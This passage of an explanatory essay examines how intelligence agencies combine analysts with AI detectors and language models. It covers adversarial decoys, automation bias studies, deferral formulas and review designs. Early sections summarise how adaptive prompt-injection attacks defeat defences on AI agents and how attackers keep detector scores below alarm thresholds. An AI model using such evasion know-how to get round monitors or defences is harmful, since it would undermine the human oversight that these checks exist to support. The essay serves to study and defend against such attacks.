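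More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap with human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, which is about their estimate of human accuracy. They estimated that reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. Better methods could greatly reduce that time, but the estimate is only for sorting tiny pictures into ten classes.

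Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and add a detector that looks for signs of tampering. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) reviewed both approaches in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* and noted that a detector trained on known attacks does poorly against unfamiliar ones. An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for a change that fools the model while keeping the detector's suspicion score below its alarm threshold.

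Miller and colleagues still saw advantages in detection. They thought an attacker was less likely to know the details of a detector than those of the model it protects. An attacker who makes an alteration stronger may also make it easier to detect. The system can then decline to classify a suspicious image and pass it to an analyst, which is called deferral.

Defences against prompt injection have the same weakness, so tests with fixed attacks can overstate their security, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, on a small language model, several defences let through few fixed attacks but up to 50% of attacks by a program that used each result to revise its text.

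*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar reversal, in which attackers who could adapt to twelve defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. It considers fixed rules outside the model that limit an AI agent's actions harder to defeat, although independent researchers have not yet tested them as thoroughly. Such rules could stop an agent from sending a file to a stranger, but they would do little to prevent a slanted summary. Opponents who cannot see the output of a secret pipeline would probably succeed less often than the attackers in these tests.

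A second model is an easy check to add, but attackers can prepare for it. Elsayed's team designed images to fool ten networks at once, then tried them on two others. The attacks worked 57% to 89% of the time, even though one of those two networks had received adversarial training. The same alterations, flipped upside down, changed fewer than 1.5% of answers. A second model helps most when it differs greatly from the first and attackers don't know which model it is.

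Against a decoy that looks perfect from above, comparing data from a second sensor may help more than having an analyst examine the image. Software can do some of that comparison without an analyst.

### Who is the source, and who gains?

People have no obvious visual advantage in detecting false text, because an invented report contains no visual errors such as a missing shadow. Synthetic photographs and videos are also becoming harder to judge by eye. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) argues that generative AI has made fabrication easier and detection harder. Convincing false photographs and documents used to require help from an intelligence agency, but now any dishonest informant can make them. Methods for evading detection software are improving along with the software.

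Software may also detect face-to-face deception better than people do. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, cites a model that used facial movements, gaze and head position to distinguish liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. He expects it to be less accurate in the field. Agencies should not assume an experienced officer's instinct is more reliable than such a tool unless they have tested both on the same cases.

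Analysts more plausibly have an advantage when they know about the source. Mulligan describes a person with a plausible government job title who wants a new income and uses a language model to invent secrets. Existing informants may fabricate because they have lost their access, fear dismissal, want more money or have begun working for the other side. A well-written report can hide this, but an analyst who knows the informant's job may realise that the informant could not have attended the meeting described.

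Similar questions would help with the false story in which an unnamed resident watched a bomber squadron leave for the east. An analyst could ask whether someone in the town could see the runway, how they knew where the aircraft were going, why a local site published a military unit's movements, and whether the authorities objected. An opponent hiding bombers under shelters would gain if foreign agencies believed the story, so analysts have reason to look for evidence that the opponent does not control.

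A language model can also apply these questions if someone instructs it to, but it may lack access to the informant's file, the case officer's doubts or an earlier report that turned out to be false. Agencies could give a model some of that information, and Mulligan himself recommends using AI to help validate informants. The analyst's advantage here may therefore come more from access to the files than from any lasting human talent.

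Analysts also have formal methods for keeping deception among the explanations they consider. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists the possible explanations, compares every piece of evidence with each of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The table applies the method to the squadron, with invented evidence.

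| Evidence | The squadron moved east | It is under shelters and the story is planted | It is under shelters and the resident was mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local site reports the move | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No bombers are visible in the open | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Fuel trucks still visit the old base | Counts against | Fits | Fits |
| The eastern base shows no new activity | Counts against | Fits | Fits |

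The first two rows fit every explanation, so they should not affect the choice between them. An analyst looking only for evidence of the move would have counted both in its favour. But the method depends on the evidence that goes into it. If the opponent also sent empty fuel trucks to the eastern base, the table could strongly favour the wrong explanation. The method also cannot easily rule out deception, since a clever enough opponent could have arranged almost any of the evidence.

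### Analysts deceived without any AI

Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Allies persuaded German intelligence that the main invasion would come near Calais. They invented an army group in south-east England and supported the story with dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and reports from double agents. The sources agreed because the Allies controlled them all. Comparing sensors or informants could have exposed the deception only if at least one was outside Allied control.

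Juan Pujol, the best-placed double agent, also got past the test of reliability over time. For years he had sent the Germans a mixture of true and false reports from a network of imaginary informants. Three days after the Normandy landings, he told them the landings were a diversion. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. A source's record of true reports is evidence of honesty only if the opponent did not supply those reports to build trust.

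The second case involved a lone fabricator instead of a state. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and said he had worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American agencies relied heavily on his reports although they had almost no direct contact with him. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003. Investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 the engineer admitted that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

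Curveball's access and motive gave good grounds for doubt, and some officers did raise concerns. Satellite images also showed a wall where he had described vehicles driving in and out. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary structure to deceive them. They used their awareness of deception to explain away evidence that his report was false.

These cases weaken the argument that analysts are a dependable defence, but they are not evidence that full automation would be safer. A language model given the same reports would have had the same agreeing sources in 1944 and the same detailed testimony in 2003. It might have given less weight to a favoured theory, or it might have repeated the theory from its instructions. In both cases, independent evidence and someone willing to let it overturn the existing view would have helped most.

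### When do an analyst and a model do better together?

An analyst and a model can do worse together than the better one would alone, even when they rely on different information. Suppose an analyst correctly judges whether an aircraft is real in 90 of 100 difficult images, and a model does so in 75. If their mistakes are independent, on average both will be right on 67.5 images and wrong on 2.5, and they will disagree on the other 30.

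If a supervisor could always tell who was right in a disagreement, the pair would reach 97.5% accuracy. If the supervisor tossed a coin, the pair would reach only 82.5%, which is worse than the analyst's 90% alone. The analyst is right in 22.5 of the 30 disagreements, so the agency would need a way of settling them that is right more than 75% of the time to improve on the analyst alone.

If the model counts aircraft in ordinary, unaltered images more accurately than a tired analyst does, letting the analyst overrule it freely will add errors. Seeing the model's answer first can also influence the analyst's answer, so the two may not be independent.

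An analyst has a good reason to overrule a detector when they can point to evidence that a colleague can check, such as a missing shadow, a radar image that shows no metal where the photograph shows a fighter aircraft, or a record that an informant never worked at the site. A general feeling that the model is wrong is a weaker reason, unless the agency has measured how often such feelings are right.

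## How do analysts fail when they review machine output?

An analyst may accept a painted aircraft once a detector has drawn a box around it, even if they would have rejected it on their own. The best-known reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject output that deserves more weight. Reviewers also lose concentration, overlook things they rarely see, and lose skills they no longer practise. The table gives an airfield example of each failure.

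| Failure | How concealment gets through | How fabrication gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The analyst trusts an image without boxes and does not search it | The analyst accepts a box around a decoy |
| Algorithm aversion | The analyst dismisses a correct detection of a disguised aircraft | The analyst dismisses a correct warning about a decoy |
| Declining attention | The analyst overlooks an unmarked aircraft late in a shift | The analyst approves boxes late in a shift without looking closely |
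| Rare-target effect | The analyst gives up searching early because most unmarked images are empty | The analyst stops looking for decoys because most boxes are right |
| Loss of skill | The analyst can no longer find aircraft without boxes | The analyst can no longer tell a decoy from an aircraft |

Every failure can therefore help both kinds of deception, but algorithm aversion mainly helps concealment, because detectors flag many aircraft and seldom flag decoys. The other failures probably also help concealment more, since a detection box at least shows the analyst where to look.

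### Accepting the machine's mistakes

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained the bias in 2010 as a problem of how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). On this view, a busy analyst gives attention to other work that seems to need it more, even without believing that the detector is infallible.

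Wrong machine output can mislead even experienced professionals, though less than it misleads novices. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from what they took to be an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In earlier research, incorrect prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers that they had found without the software.

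Machine output also commonly influences analysts in subtler ways. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image samples, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

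A common way to measure such influence is the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is a person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose an analyst correctly counts four interceptors, a detector fooled by painted silhouettes counts eight, and the analyst settles on six. The weight is 0.5, and the report includes two aircraft that do not exist. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did.

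The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. An agency that lets analysts approve a detection with one click but requires a written justification to reject it may therefore encourage them to approve decoys.

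Showing analysts the model's reasoning does not reliably help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. When a model has combined several hundred reports, its output is hard to check, so an explanation may only make the conclusion more persuasive.

Drafts from language models may be especially hard to question. A June 2026 article in the CIA's journal argued that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when under time pressure. It also warned that a model can influence how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. The article did not include an experiment or measure how often analysts accept a bad draft. Its claims are plausible, though, because a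 false sentence in a draft can look just like a true one.

### An aircraft experiment with cadets and the public

Two linked experiments tested automation bias on a task similar to the airfield example. In the earlier one, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then identified ten partly obscured aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

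After most identifications, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. They randomly varied these descriptions and whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

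Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the rate measures reliance rather than error, since changing an answer was sometimes correct. The fall to 16% is less certain because few participants scored near the top of the scale for knowledge and experience.

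In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey (2022) who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers roughly 60% as often as the public did. In the text, Kahn and colleagues give average switching rates across the experimental conditions of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. Their descriptive tables give 14% and 23%, which are the shares of all rounds with advice in which people changed their answer. Kahn and colleagues do not explain why the two sets of figures differ, but the ratio between cadets and the public is similar in both.

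Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice.

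Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description did not indicate whether a recommendation was right. Real test results help predict how a detector will perform on ordinary images, but they can mislead if the tests did not include deception. An analyst who knows that a detector has passed extensive tests may trust it more even when an opponent has altered the image.

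To measure mistakes, the researchers used only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against a visual guide.

| Result with AI advice, easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

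The shares of all rounds appear to include rounds with both correct and wrong advice, which would explain why the predicted rates are about twice as high. The predicted rates better show what happens when a model is wrong. Cadets followed the error about one time in twelve, and members of the public almost one time in five.

The gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex, none of which significantly predicted mistakes. It is therefore difficult to say why the cadets made fewer mistakes. Kahn and colleagues suggest military and AI training as the reason, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 invited, and they answered three years after the public did.

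Participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission. It therefore provides some evidence about fabrication but almost none about concealment.

Better models may also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An improved detector could therefore make fewer mistakes but leave analysts less likely to catch the ones that remain. An opponent who understood this could build up analysts' trust before an attack.

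### Rejecting correct advice

The 45% rate of rejecting correct advice is probably misleading. If half of the advice was correct, as the random assignment would imply, participants "rejected" about 90% of it. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to match it, so they seem to have counted many people as rejecting advice when they had already answered correctly and saw no reason to change. They acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often people reject good advice.

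On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members had reported it descending towards the ship.

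The crew expected an attack and interpreted the evidence accordingly. Analysts who expect deception could likewise dismiss a real squadron as decoys, much as analysts in the Curveball case explained away contrary evidence.

The opposite error has also occurred in air defence. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. Greater scepticism might have prevented these accidents, whereas the Vincennes crew might have avoided its shootdown by trusting the machine more. A general instruction to trust the machine more or less would therefore tend to replace one error with the other, so reviewers need some way of telling which outputs are wrong.

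*Trusting the Tool* points out that false alarms are a common reason people stop using a good system. If most of a detector's alerts are sheds and shadows, analysts will learn to dismiss them, and may then dismiss the one that shows a bomber. Lowering the detector's cut-off to catch more disguised aircraft could therefore backfire, because it would also produce more false alarms.

### Attention over a long watch

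In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it has influenced ideas about how long people should monitor a screen.

The vigilance results apply best to an analyst on the loop who watches a live stream of alerts or video. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that people in vigilance experiments look for brief signals, whereas a radiologist examines an image that stays on the screen until they move on. An analyst studying a satellite photograph can also look again, so a lapse of attention need not cause a miss, although a tired analyst may not bother.

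Some organisations already limit how long people monitor a screen, but not always on good evidence. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), at Sandia National Laboratories, examined the practice of limiting American airport security officers to 30 minutes at a time at the X-ray screen. They could not establish where the limit came from and proposed experiments to find out whether it was the best one. An intelligence agency that copied it would have little reason to think that it suits analysts reviewing satellite images or translated news.

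### Missing what is rarely there

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered displays somewhat like airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

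In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults who searched for tools among other objects. The miss rates were 10%, 19% and 31% when tools appeared in 50%, 10% and 2% of displays. But half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed only 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit.

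If this were the whole explanation, an undo button would solve most of the problem. But Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and so are unlikely to press the wrong key in haste. They cited a large study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy.

A study in a working clinic found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cancer cases from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising the added cases. They missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer,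 they missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

The test session differed from the clinic in the frequency of cancer, and the radiologists in the test session also knew they were in a study. However, airport screening provides similar evidence. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport officers searched X-rays of five sets of bags and were better at finding weapons in the one set where weapons were common.

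Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell targets from other objects, called sensitivity ($d'$), from their reluctance to report a target, called the criterion ($c$):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

$H$ is the share of targets that the person reports, $F$ is the share of target-free displays on which they raise a false alarm, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Among Fleck and Mitroff's participants who could not correct their answers, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rare. Applying the formulas to the group averages gives a sensitivity of about 3.7 whether tools were common or rare, and a criterion that rises from 0.6 to 1.4. Participants could recognise rare tools just as well as common ones, but were much less willing to report them.

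*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, people became much more likely to answer "absent", but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the researchers found signs of publication bias and could not obtain usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they were right. Intelligence analysts rarely get such quick feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the effect on them.

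Analysts are often right to be reluctant to report a rare target. Suppose they check 10,000 images in which the detector found nothing, and 100 of them contain a hidden aircraft. With the error rates from the clinic, where radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of healthy cases, the analysts would find 70 of the aircraft and raise 1,980 false alarms. With the rates from the test session, where false alarms rose to 27%, they would find 88 aircraft and raise 2,673 false alarms, or about 39 more false alarms for each additional aircraft. The difference in false alarm rates was not statistically significant, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but an agency would have to accept some extra work to find more hidden targets.

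People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An analyst who finds ordinary aircraft every day may therefore still overlook an unfamiliar kind of decoy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that most attempts to remedy the rare-target effect have failed, although adding bursts of common targets helped but also increased false alarms.

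### Loss of skill

Automation bias can affect an analyst on the first day with a new tool, whereas loss of skill develops over months or years and can remain after the tool is switched off. Some of the clearest evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. A 2025 study in a Lancet journal examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in about 28% of examinations in the months before the introduction and about 22% in the months afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the decline.

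An agency might not notice a similar decline among its imagery analysts. An analyst who can no longer search an airfield unaided will still produce good counts as long as the detector works. The weakness appears only when the detector fails, for instance because an opponent has disguised the aircraft. People are also poor judges of what they have learned. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on knowledge work in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

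New analysts may be at greater risk than experienced ones because they could fail to acquire the skill at all. The CIA journal article argued that writing with AI may reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts learn to think about a problem and develop judgement, but it reported no measurements of this either. If it is right, agencies that automate routine work to free people for difficult judgements could also remove much of the practice that prepares them to make those judgements.

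### Random errors and chosen errors

The experiments mostly measured how people handle errors that nobody had designed to fool them. In the aircraft study, a random draw decided when the advice was wrong. Dratsch's team chose wrong suggestions for the mammograms, but the cancers and healthy tissue in the images were real, and nobody had made the tumours resemble healthy tissue in the view that a radiologist is most likely to check.

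An opponent chooses which error to cause and can make it look plausible. A random error might label a hangar as a fighter, which an analyst would easily reject. A competent deception planner would paint the silhouette of a fighter the base usually has, where it usually parks. Analysts would therefore probably follow wrong advice more often than measured if the fabrication were well planned. They could follow it less often if the fabrication were clumsy, such as a silhouette without a shadow, or if they already suspected the site.

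The harder rounds of the aircraft study come closest to deliberate concealment. In these rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, and participants could not verify the advice by eye. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left these rounds out of their accuracy figures, because participants could not have known the right answer. But an opponent would try to create this situation, and the published rates cover only conditions that favoured the reviewer.

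Few experiments have tested working intelligence analysts. Cadets, radiologists, pathologists and airport officers do some of the same tasks, but an analyst can often take longer, request another image, consult a colleague or report that the evidence is inconclusive. Those options should reduce errors, although managers who expect faster work may remove some of them. An agency could measure its own analysts' error rates with seeded test items, much as Evans and colleagues did in the clinic. It could also use blind reading, in which analysts record a judgement before seeing the machine's output, to measure how much that output changes their judgements.

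## Should analysts approve each product or supervise the system?

An agency can require an analyst to approve each product before release, or it can let the system publish by itself while analysts supervise. Approval gives the analyst a chance to stop a false report, but it takes time on every product, including correct ones. Supervision takes much less time, but the supervisor may learn about a false report only after a reader has acted on it.

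Neither approving each product nor supervising the system does much by itself to reveal what an opponent has concealed. An analyst who sees only what the machine flagged can reject a fabrication but cannot find what the machine missed. Adding reviewers doesn't help, because if the draft omits a hidden aircraft, everyone who reads only that draft will miss it. Lawfare makes the broader point that AI may select, rank or summarise information wrongly before an analyst sees it.

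People must therefore see some of the discarded material too. An agency's possible designs differ mainly in how much of it people see and in who or what selects it.

### Approval of every product

When analysts approve each product, they see a finished draft, ideally with its sources, and can approve, correct or reject it before anyone else reads it. This works well against fabrications that leave visible traces, such as a report of eight interceptors whose attached image shows four without shadows. It works less well against a false sentence that cites the agency's own earlier reporting, because nothing in the draft prompts the analyst to trace the claim further back.

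Analysts who approve each product will usually miss a concealed squadron, because the system either writes nothing about it or reports that the airfield is unchanged. An agency could make these misses easier to catch by having the system also report what it did *not* find. For each important airfield, it might produce a daily statement such as "no bombers visible", with the original image attached. An analyst could then check the statement against the image, as long as the list of airfields was short enough for someone to open every image.

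The main drawback of approving each product is the time it takes. Ten analysts who spend six minutes on each draft can approve 800 in an eight-hour day. If the system writes 8,000 a day, they have 36 seconds for each, and the agency must hire more analysts, delay the products or accept a much weaker check.

### Approval of high-consequence products only

An agency can save most of that time by reserving approval for products in which an error would do serious harm. Obvious candidates would be targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, the areas where Whitworth thought a human might need to double-check. The analyst keeps the same powers and has more time to use them, but all other products go out unchecked.

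Rating a product's consequences is difficult because a person or software must do it before knowing whether the product is true. A fabricated report of bombers preparing to attack looks important, so it goes to an analyst. Successful concealment produces a dull report, such as "No change at the airfield", which seems safe to release automatically even though it could do great damage if it is false. Rating products by subject instead of content would avoid much of this problem, because every report on the bomber base would go to an analyst, including reports that nothing had happened.

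Minor products also feed into major ones. The false story about a bomber squadron moving east would enter the pipeline through a routine daily summary, which few agencies would rate as high-consequence. An analyst who approved only the later assessment would see the claim without its original source. One remedy is to require that analyst to check any unreviewed product that a key judgement depends on.

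### Deferral of uncertain cases

In deferral, the model handles most cases and passes the rest to an analyst. The analyst sees the original item, usually before any product goes out, and decides the case. The simplest version sends the analyst every detection that scores below a threshold. A better version also accounts for how well the analyst is likely to do.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how a model can learn this from examples. Each training example needs an item, the correct answer and the answer that a human expert gave. The system has a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. Training tries to minimise the average loss of the whole system:

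$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0] + \big(\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]+c(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the item, $y$ is the correct answer, $h(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $m$ is the expert's. The rejector $r(x)$ is 0 if the classifier answers and 1 if the expert does. Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when its bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss whoever gives it. Consulting the expert adds a further $c(x)$, which can represent the analyst's time.

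The best policy is to hand over a case when the classifier's expected error is at least as large as the expert's expected error plus the cost of asking:

$$\max_{y} P(y \mid x) \;\le\; P(m = y \mid x) - c(x)$$

The left side is the probability that the classifier's best answer is right, and $P(m=y \mid x)$ is the probability that the expert is right. Suppose an analyst correctly identifies 90% of images like the one in question, and the agency counts the analyst's time as equivalent to a 5% chance of error. The model should hand over the image if its best answer is at most 85% likely to be right.

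Mozannar and Sontag trained a single network with the ordinary labels plus one extra output for handing the case to an expert. Training rewards a high score for the correct label on every example, and a high score for the extra output on examples that the expert got right. The alternative is to train the classifier alone and then compare its confidence with an estimate of the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag gave an example in which this fails. A simple classifier was trained on two groups of cases and did badly on both, although the expert could already handle one group perfectly. A classifier trained to take the expert into account would have concentrated on the other group. This could matter for a small detector running on a satellite, which may not have the capacity to handle every kind of case well.

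The rule is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. A trained model estimates the chance that its answer is right from past examples, and an adversarial input is designed to make that estimate wrong. If a painted silhouette scores 97% for "MiG-31", that is well above 85%, so the model keeps the case. Deferral is useful for blurred images, unfamiliar equipment and clumsy decoys, which tend to lower the score. But the model does not defer when a fabrication scores high, so the analyst never receives the most successful ones.

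Concealment is an even harder problem, because most patches of tarmac are empty and a detector's high confidence that they are empty is usually justified. An agency can compensate by penalising a miss more heavily than a false alarm, which Mozannar and Sontag's general framework allows. In the table, a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and asking the analyst carries a penalty of 0.05. The analyst finds 90% of disguised aircraft and raises a false alarm on 4% of empty patches. These numbers are invented for illustration.

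| Model's estimate that an aircraft is present | Cost of a miss | Expected cost of answering "empty" | Expected cost of handing over | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.09 | Answers "empty" |
| 2% | 20 | 0.40 | 0.13 | Hands over |
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.02 | 0.09 | Answers "empty" |

With a higher penalty for a miss, the model sends the partly disguised aircraft in the second row to an analyst. In the last row, a better disguise lowers the model's estimate to 0.1%, and the model still doesn't send the case to an analyst. The agency could raise the penalty again, but the model would then send analysts many more patches of empty tarmac.

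Deferral also assumes that conditions stay much the same. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares policies under a fixed mix of cases and acknowledges that changes in experts' behaviour or availability would need a different model. An opponent can change the mix of cases on purpose, and analysts are least available during a crisis. Research on attacks against deferral is recent. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes itself as the first study of the subject.

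### Supervision with power to halt or recall

A supervisor monitors the whole system while it releases products. The supervisor's screen might show the number of detections at each airfield, the share of alerts that turned out to be false, and how often sensors disagree. The supervisor can stop the system or withdraw products it has already released.

Supervising the system can reveal patterns that someone reviewing single images would miss. Ukraine's military intelligence service noticed a rise in false positives across its radar images and blamed a new generation of decoys. But one well-placed false report barely changes the totals, and concealment may appear only as a fall in the count, which looks the same as a squadron leaving the base.

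A supervisor who can only switch off all reporting will hesitate to do so over a suspicion about one airfield, because that would be very disruptive. A more practical system would let the supervisor suspend a single model, source or site and pass that work to analysts. The agency would need to keep enough people who could still do the work unaided.

A fixed rule can also make it easier to halt the system. Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm, although the Maven Smart System supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Intelligence agencies could adopt a similar trigger for their reporting. For example, automatic reporting on an airfield might stop whenever the counts from photographs and radar differed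 by more than three aircraft. The supervisor would then not have to persuade anyone that a vague suspicion justified the delay.

Recall works best for products that readers don't act on immediately. An agency can correct an estimate of a bomber fleet before it influences next year's budget, but recalling a threat warning is too late once a pilot has turned away. The agency also needs a record of who received each product and which later products relied on it. Otherwise, a correction may reach the original readers but miss a minister who learned the false claim from a later assessment.

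### Random audit

In a random audit, analysts check a sample of items against the original data, usually after the system has processed them. They can correct individual errors, but the main benefit is learning how often the system is wrong. If the sample includes discarded material, analysts can also estimate how much triage misses, which they cannot do by reviewing finished products.

The chance that a sample of $n$ items contains at least one hidden aircraft is:

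$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is the share of discarded images that contain one. If the share is one in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 images has a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditors also have to notice it. If they missed 30% of hidden aircraft, which is the rate at which radiologists missed the added cancers in the clinic, the chance of finding at least one would fall to about 88%.

Audits are much worse at catching a single targeted deception. Suppose the agency discards a million images, and a hidden squadron appears in only 20 of them. A random sample of 3,000 would have only about a 6% chance of including any of those 20. An audit that finds no missed aircraft is therefore good evidence that the system isn't missing them widely, but it could easily overlook one squadron, even the most important one. The agency can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from important sites.

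### Blind reading of a priority set

An agency can go further and have analysts read all of the material on a short list of important subjects. The analysts record their judgements before seeing the machine's output, and someone then compares the two. If the analyst found a Tu-95 and the detector found nothing, the detector may have missed a disguised aircraft. If the detector counted eight interceptors and the analyst counted four, the other four may be painted shapes.

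This design gives analysts a better chance than the other five do of finding concealed aircraft at the listed sites, but it offers nothing elsewhere. It also fails if the deception fools both the person and the model, for instance when the bombers are inside closed shelters. The analysts must receive every image of the site, because a triage model that removed some of them would influence the reading before it began.

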